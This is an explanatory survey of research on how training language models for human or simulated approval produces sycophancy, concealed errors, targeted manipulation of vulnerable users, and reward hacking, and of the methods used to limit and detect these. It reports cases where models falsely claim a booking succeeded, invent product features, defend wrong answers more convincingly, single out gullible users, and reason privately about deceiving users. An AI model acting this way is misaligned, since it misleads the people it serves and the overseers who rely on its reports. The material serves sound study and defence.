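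Optimisation also tends to exploit the detector's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish phrases such as "you're right that" from deeper sycophancy, in which a model argues for the user's view and leaves out the evidence against it. They expect simple penalties to work only on the phrases. A model penalised for saying that Zuma was still president might instead describe his time in office without mentioning that he left.

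Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler remedy that requires no detector. They had the Claude 2 preference model score answers after an added exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Selecting answers with this modified version reduced sycophancy compared with the unmodified one, but both versions did much worse than an ideal preference model that always favours the truth. When choosing among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the unmodified preference model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for the ideal model. The ideal model failed in those cases because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

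### Sycophancy in current models

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the most recent large comparison, found sycophancy in all 102 models it tested, which came from 17 companies and included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. When users described a decision and the option they were leaning towards, every model gave more considerations for that option than against it. On average, every model also agreed with users and flattered them. Newer models were neither more nor less sycophantic than older ones.

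Models differ much more in how often they challenge a claim that calls for correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 3,298 prompts containing such claims to 14 models, the newest from early 2026. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The two studies are compatible, because a model may correct outright errors and still take the user's side when a decision has no right answer.

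On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the prompt raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, for example. A profile of someone else had little effect. Because the users were invented, these figures show how sensitive the models are to such profiles rather than how often they mislead real people.

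## How models learn to mislead the people who rate them

Besides encouraging sycophancy, training for approval can teach a model to make its mistakes look right or to hide its failures, even when the user has no opinion. Suppose a user who knows nothing about South African politics asks who was president in 2020. The model wrongly answers "Jacob Zuma" and adds an invented quotation from a government website. The user approves of the answer because it looks well supported, not because it flatters them.

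In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues also distinguish sycophancy, which exploits a surface feature that tends to earn high ratings, from concealed errors, which exploit a blind spot in the human or automated rater. A penalty for endorsing users' false beliefs, such as the one Shapira and colleagues propose, would not address the invented quotation.

### Why hidden facts make deception pay

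Suppose a model tries to book a flight and gets an error message that the user can't see. The user rates it 0 if it reports the error and 1 if it says the flight is booked, the same rating a real booking would get. Strong optimisation for these ratings can therefore make false claims common, even if the starting model rarely makes them. Asking for the rating at the airport would remove the incentive, because the user would know by then whether the flight was booked. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about raters who see only part of what a model does, describes a similar case in which a model gives the desired answer and secretly edits a file to make it appear true.

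*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a difference between foresight and hindsight. Users who rate advice immediately are rating the outcome they expect, which the model's own words shape, while users who rate it later know what happened.

The researchers tested the idea with a Llama-2-7B shop assistant that could see the features of three products. The customer, played by a larger Llama model, had to rely on what the assistant said. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the required feature was worth −1. A suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on its price. When the researchers trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily but the average value to the customer fell below zero, so customers would have been better off on average buying nothing. When a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution,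 the trained assistant falsely said that two of the products had it.

In the researchers' alternative, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome before the customer gives a rating. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and value, and the assistant admitted that no television had 8K resolution. The simulation can contain errors without encouraging deception, because the assistant's claims don't change which features the simulated product has. The researchers report that people in a user study also made better choices with this assistant and were more satisfied. The method is harder to apply to factual questions, since a user who is told that Zuma was president may never experience an outcome that reveals the mistake.

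A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured what assistants trained on immediate ratings said about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that this product had the feature the customer wanted.

| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
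| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model about the feature in multiple-choice form and treated the probability of its answer as a measure of its belief. They concluded that training had mostly left these beliefs intact but weakened their connection to what the model told customers. If so, giving the model better information would not solve the problem. But the measure is indirect, because a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect the information it uses in conversation.

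### Wrong answers that convince people

The raters in those training runs were language models, and people might be harder to fool. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the answers that 7-billion-parameter models gave before and after PPO training. In a reading task from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a task from the APPS benchmark, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

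The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for that problem, out of an average of 34. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

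In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. In the table, "wrong answers approved" covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

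| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the raters' error rate rose above the 50% expected from guessing.

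Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or relied on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. Training also made the programs harder to read and better at passing the kind of test a rater would write. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program failed the first test its rater wrote but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

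Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, which improved accuracy and raised raters' approval of wrong answers much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

Finally, Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs from their model's internal activations. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing.

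### Missing text in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

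They then repeated the experiment for the general reward, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also used the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but brought back the problems with missing text, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

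The original researchers defended their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that many developers without the computing power of the largest laboratories also shorten texts. The researchers had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

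That is a reasonable way to study raters who can't check the facts, but it makes the experiment much less typical of RLHF than the original paper implied. A policy that can't find the right answer has little to gain from trying to be accurate. The reading results therefore show what can happen when the policy and the reward model both lack the evidence, not that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The programming results are less affected. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat either study with human raters, so no one has yet shown how much people would be misled after the corrections.

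### Training on simulated thumbs

Paid raters usually judge a model's answers without the model knowing anything about them. Users reveal much more about themselves, which gives a model trained on their feedback a chance to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment.)

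The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies on a 1-to-10 scale from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual good and bad examples instead of pairs.

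| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success or avoid the subject |
| Advice | A good experience after a risky choice | To play down the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

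The starting model behaved well in nearly all these conversations, except some about advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The booking model learned several ways to avoid a bad rating. Sometimes it said a failed booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. The last two are harder to recognise as deception because they can be done without saying anything false.

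### Singling out a small group of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. The researchers therefore made most users reward sound advice and only a small share reward replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Each conversation came with notes on the user's background, which described users in the smaller group as easily led or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

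A model can learn to mislead such a small group because the optimal policy is calculated separately for each prompt. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice always earns 0. If the model can't tell users apart, encouragement earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, so training favors sound advice. If notes in the prompt identify the 2%, encouragement earns +1 on their prompts and −1 on the others, so the optimal policy encourages them and gives everyone else sound advice. The group's rarity affects only how many examples the model has to learn from.

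The model could also learn which users to target from notes that described no weakness. In tests where half the users rewarded harmful replies, the researchers made a favourite colour the only difference between the groups. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullible users. In another test, the two groups began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behaviour and 20% of conversations with those who didn't. Removing personal notes from the prompt would therefore not fully solve the problem.

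### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues added examples from two safety datasets to each round of training. This helped little in therapy-style conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples taught the model how to respond to other prompts, while user ratings still rewarded harmful replies in the therapy-style conversations.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and one further version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-style and political conversations, the filter detected most of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained.

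In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed many of these subtler replies, even though it was shown the error message and told that hiding errors counted as deception. Training reinforces the highest-rated conversations that pass the filter, so it favours replies that please users and that the judge doesn't flag.

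Standard safety tests often missed the change. The researchers used a test of toxic language and two sycophancy tests from a 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users did so, the scores did not differ from the original's. Adding safety data improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer relying on these tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

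A judge did better when it examined conversations like those used in training, but it still struggled with subtle steering in the booking and advice settings. Outside testers usually can't run this check because they don't have the training prompts.

The researchers also asked a therapy-trained model to write private reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, and it often proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. Training hadn't included any written reasoning, so rewarding the replies had apparently changed the reasoning too. Monitoring the reasoning might expose some manipulation, but a monitor could accept the model's justification, and the reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply.

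More recent tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether it changes people's beliefs and decisions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines behaviour aimed at a small group, which a test with typical participants could miss.

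### What this says about deployed assistants

Williams and colleagues tested their models on simulated users. Testing on real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who made a risky choice always had a good experience. They argue that the feedback doesn't have to represent most users, because a small minority who reward harmful replies can be enough to make a model learn harmful behavior.

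This answers the objection that most people would not reward such replies, but the simulations still differ from deployed systems in other ways. Williams and colleagues rewarded the model only for user satisfaction and trained it until satisfaction stopped rising, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined users' reactions with other rewards. The simulations show that user feedback can teach a model targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

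Real users sometimes approve of conversations that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to study a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming an imagined conspiracy. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, though vulnerable users won't necessarily reward harmful replies.

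The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the assistant. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values. Many of these users had expressed regret, so they evidently knew something had gone wrong.

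This pattern fits the idea that people penalise only the harm they can see, but it doesn't prove that the misleading replies caused the higher ratings. People who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed may also give a thumbs-up more readily. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply, and they didn't train a model on the ratings.

They tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out replies that undermine users' judgement, and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of such replies. This preference model would therefore be unlikely to amplify the problem as raw thumbs ratings might, but it wouldn't correct it either.

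## Limiting over-optimisation and combining several rewards

Training against a flawed reward often improves a model at first, when answers that score higher also tend to be better. Later, the measured reward keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

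### The curve of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking it with human raters would have taken too many labels, so they treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of that model's judgements, then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded the scores from both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter one.

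One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" One of the small reward models scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and a description of a tornado highest among 100. It gave the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge answer 0.23, but their true scores were −0.34 and 0.48.

Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $R$ the gain in true score. The fitted curves are

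$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The gain is largest where the slope $a - 2bd$ is zero, at $d = a/2b$, and its value there is $a^2/4b$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$.

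| Answers sampled (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers would thus be no better than choosing from six. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain is $b\,d$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the maximum gain is 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4.

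Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality declined more slowly. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

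True quality declines under optimisation only if the reward model's errors grow as answers become unusual. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors alone don't cause a decline. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better in true quality. Further optimisation therefore still improves true quality, but by half as much as it raises the score.

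*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than this overall pattern.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but not by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

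$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting errors. More data raises this limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted their experiments closely, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model. They selected and reweighted stored answers instead of training policies, and their true scores also came from a reward model.

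### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty is still the most common control on over-optimisation. Lambert observes that developers often adopt other regularisers for one model and drop them for the next. But evidence that the penalty improves the final trade-off is weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

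*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Every version showed similar reward hacking when a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the results.

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cited in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), makes this point about errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the starting model gives a nonsensical answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising that answer's probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but only 0.08 to the KL divergence, so at ordinary values of $\beta$ the penalty is far too small to offset the gain.

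A strong penalty also has a drawback. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had reduced the share of accepted answers that exploited the checker, but raising $\beta$ to 0.3 undid this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The ideal penalised policy keeps the starting model's proportions among answers with equal rewards, as it did for the Ramaphosa answer and "I don't know", even when those proportions are bad. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes limiting drift in a compressed internal representation instead, to leave the policy more freedom.

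Early stopping ends training when a second measure stops improving. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each part. They optimised the policy against one model and monitored its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. This comparison detects quirks of a single reward model, but if the raters preferred flattery, both scores would keep rising. The second measure also becomes somewhat less reliable each time a developer uses it, because picking the best of 50 checkpoints is a mild form of best-of-N selection.

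### Ensembles, length correction and fresh labels

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each give a sound answer 2 points, and give a flawed one 5, 1 and 1. The flawed answer scores higher under the first model alone and under the average (2.33 to 2), but the sound answer scores higher if the lowest of the three scores is used (2 to 1). If all three models overrate the flawed answer, no way of combining their scores helps.

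Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to share some flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two ensemble papers from 2024. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help, and according to the other paper's title, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring, and taking the lowest score can penalise good answers that only one model misjudges.

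Length correction lowers the scores of longer answers, which reward models often overrate. It removes one known shortcut but leaves the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that adding it to DPO changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Shortening answers from rubric-trained models also did not make the answers more appropriate. A fixed penalty per token also discourages detail that a user needs.

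Collecting new labels on the current policy's answers addresses the errors more directly, because raters see the odd answers that the old reward model overrated. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages and the distances add up, the final gain rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the reinforcement learning example above, dividing the distance to the original peak into four stages would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24.

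That estimate is probably too optimistic. The fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the formula implies unlimited gains from ever shorter stages, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail at small distances. Still, refreshing can matter a great deal, as repeated retraining of the discriminator did for the user simulator UserLM-2.0.

New labels are expensive and repeat any mistake that raters make consistently. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues also warn that when a policy and an evaluator adapt to each other, they may converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

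### Weighted sums, gates and constraints

A developer who wants answers to be both true and helpful has to combine at least two scores. Suppose a user asks how Jacob Zuma left office, and the policy could write either of two answers.

| Answer | Factual score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Lively, with seven of ten claims supported | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Plain, with every claim supported | 1.0 | 0.5 |

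A weighted sum with equal weights gives the lively answer 0.85 and the plain one 0.75, so training favours the lively answer. A sum is simple and rewards every improvement, but it lets helpfulness make up for falsehood. The right weights are also hard to know in advance. When Meta raised the weight on predicted heart reactions, hearts increased while helpfulness fell.

A gate rewards helpfulness only if the answer passes a factual test. If the test requires support for every claim, the lively answer gets 0 and the plain one 0.5, so training favours the plain answer. This strict gate prevents charm from making up for an error, but a good answer loses its whole reward if the checker wrongly flags a claim. A gate can also leave GRPO with nothing to learn from when every sampled answer fails. A looser gate that required only some factual credit would let both answers through and favour the lively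 one.

Constrained optimisation maximises one score while keeping the average of another at or above a floor. If the average factual score must be at least 0.85, the best policy gives each of the two answers half the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.75. If the same floor applied to every answer separately, it would act as a gate.

Training can enforce a constraint by automatically adjusting a weight, $\lambda$. The policy maximises helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times the factual score, and $\lambda$ rises when the average factual score is below the floor and falls when it is above. Here the two answers score equally at $\lambda = 0.5/0.3$, or about 1.67. A lower $\lambda$ favours the lively answer and a higher one favours the plain answer, so $\lambda$ hovers around that point. *IR³* (2026) proposes such a weight to keep a measure of reward hacking below a ceiling. The agreement penalty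 that Shapira and colleagues derived works on the same principle, with the starting model's rate of agreement as the limit.

No published study seems to compare all three methods on the same model and data. In the closest comparison, Ryu and colleagues tested a plain average of precision and coverage, which is a form of sum, against a harmonic mean, which falls between a sum and a gate because it stays low if either score is low. The harmonic mean raised coverage of medical rubrics much more, but the plain average gave slightly higher precision. In the grounding experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues, a mixed reward kept more of the required content than strict grounding alone, but fewer answers were fully grounded. Neither study tested a constraint.

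### Controls that need a second measure

Early stopping and constraints work only if the second measure is harder to exploit than the reward. If a fact-checker accepts invented quotations, requiring a minimum score from it won't rule them out, and training will favour them whenever they help the policy reach that minimum. A gate likewise depends on its test, and refreshing a reward model depends on raters who can recognise the new faults. These methods move the problem from the reward to the second measure. That can still be worthwhile, because a developer can run a slow, careful check on a few thousand answers but not on every training sample.

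A developer can use a KL penalty, length correction or ensemble without a second measure, but needs one to choose the strength of the penalty or correction and to check whether any of the three has worked.

### Detecting reward hacking

The usual warning sign of over-optimisation is a gap between the training reward and the score from a held-out judge, a model not used in training. In the experiment with the Qwen3-14B judge, the policies looked successful by the training score, but the scores from gpt-oss-120b revealed the problem. A held-out judge misses errors that exploit a weakness it shares with the training judge, so a judge from a different developer, or one with access to documents, is a better test.

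People can spot-check answers for faults that no judge was told to look for, but random checks easily miss rare behaviour. If 2% of answers exploit the reward, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is 90%. Checking the answers on which two judges disagree most would find some hacks sooner, though not those that fool both. Spot checks also won't help if the people doing them can't verify the answers, as in the experiments where trained models became better at defending wrong answers.

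Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, looked for a way to read how a model exploits its reward. Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in billions of weights. Prompt optimisation instead leaves the weights unchanged and has a second language model rewrite the instructions, keeping versions that earn more reward. If the reward has a loophole, those instructions may describe it in plain English.

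The researchers tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B in three environments with deliberate loopholes. In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for choosing the hinted answer. In Targeted Sycophancy, users asked about delusional ideas. Notes on their past conversations showed whether they trusted AI blindly, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with those who did and giving the others a sensible reply.

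In Word Chain, the model had to connect two words through common phrases, then list every reason its links might be invalid. Because the judge read this list and a single invalid link reduced the reward to zero, the model had an incentive to leave out possible problems.

The table shows the instructions that earned the most reward in each environment. For Hinted MMLU, it shows one of six hint types. The intended score measures what the researchers actually wanted, and the last column covers only cases where hacking was possible.

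| Environment | Training reward | Intended score | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (answer in metadata) | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The Word Chain instructions included the line "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." Biddulph and Carroll gave another language model a description of each hack and had it search for the hack in the optimised instructions, or in the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. Among Word Chain models that hacked often, the searching model found the hack in the reasoning about 1% of the time. It found the hack in the instructions 93% of the time when the optimiser had been told to look for hacks, and 32% of the time when it hadn't, though the 32% figure comes from a single run.

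The advantage was smaller in the other environments. In Targeted Sycophancy, the search found the hack in the reasoning of the most frequent hackers 45% of the time, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been about 75% with a different judge. Two people who checked a sample agreed with the automated judges on 88% of labels.

Readable instructions are also easy to edit. Deleting the parts that described the hack reduced hacking in Word Chain from 47.0% to 24.7% on average, and raised the intended score from 0.39 to 0.49. Reinforcement learning used roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimisation, so a developer could use prompt optimisation to look for loopholes before starting an expensive training run.

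In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so training may find loopholes that the prompt optimiser misses. Giving the optimiser answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning narrowed this gap in Word Chain. The study covered only simple hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning. For complicated hacks, such as exploits in programming tasks, the researchers expect the model's written reasoning to be about as revealing as the optimiser's instructions.

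Whoever reads the instructions also has to recognise the hack. When the editing model received only a general definition of reward hacking, hacking in Word Chain fell only from 47.0% to 43.4%. The editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it hadn't been told that users had asked for criticism. Instructions optimised against a fact-checker could be just as ambiguous, since "leave out doubtful details" might make answers more accurate or just less informative.
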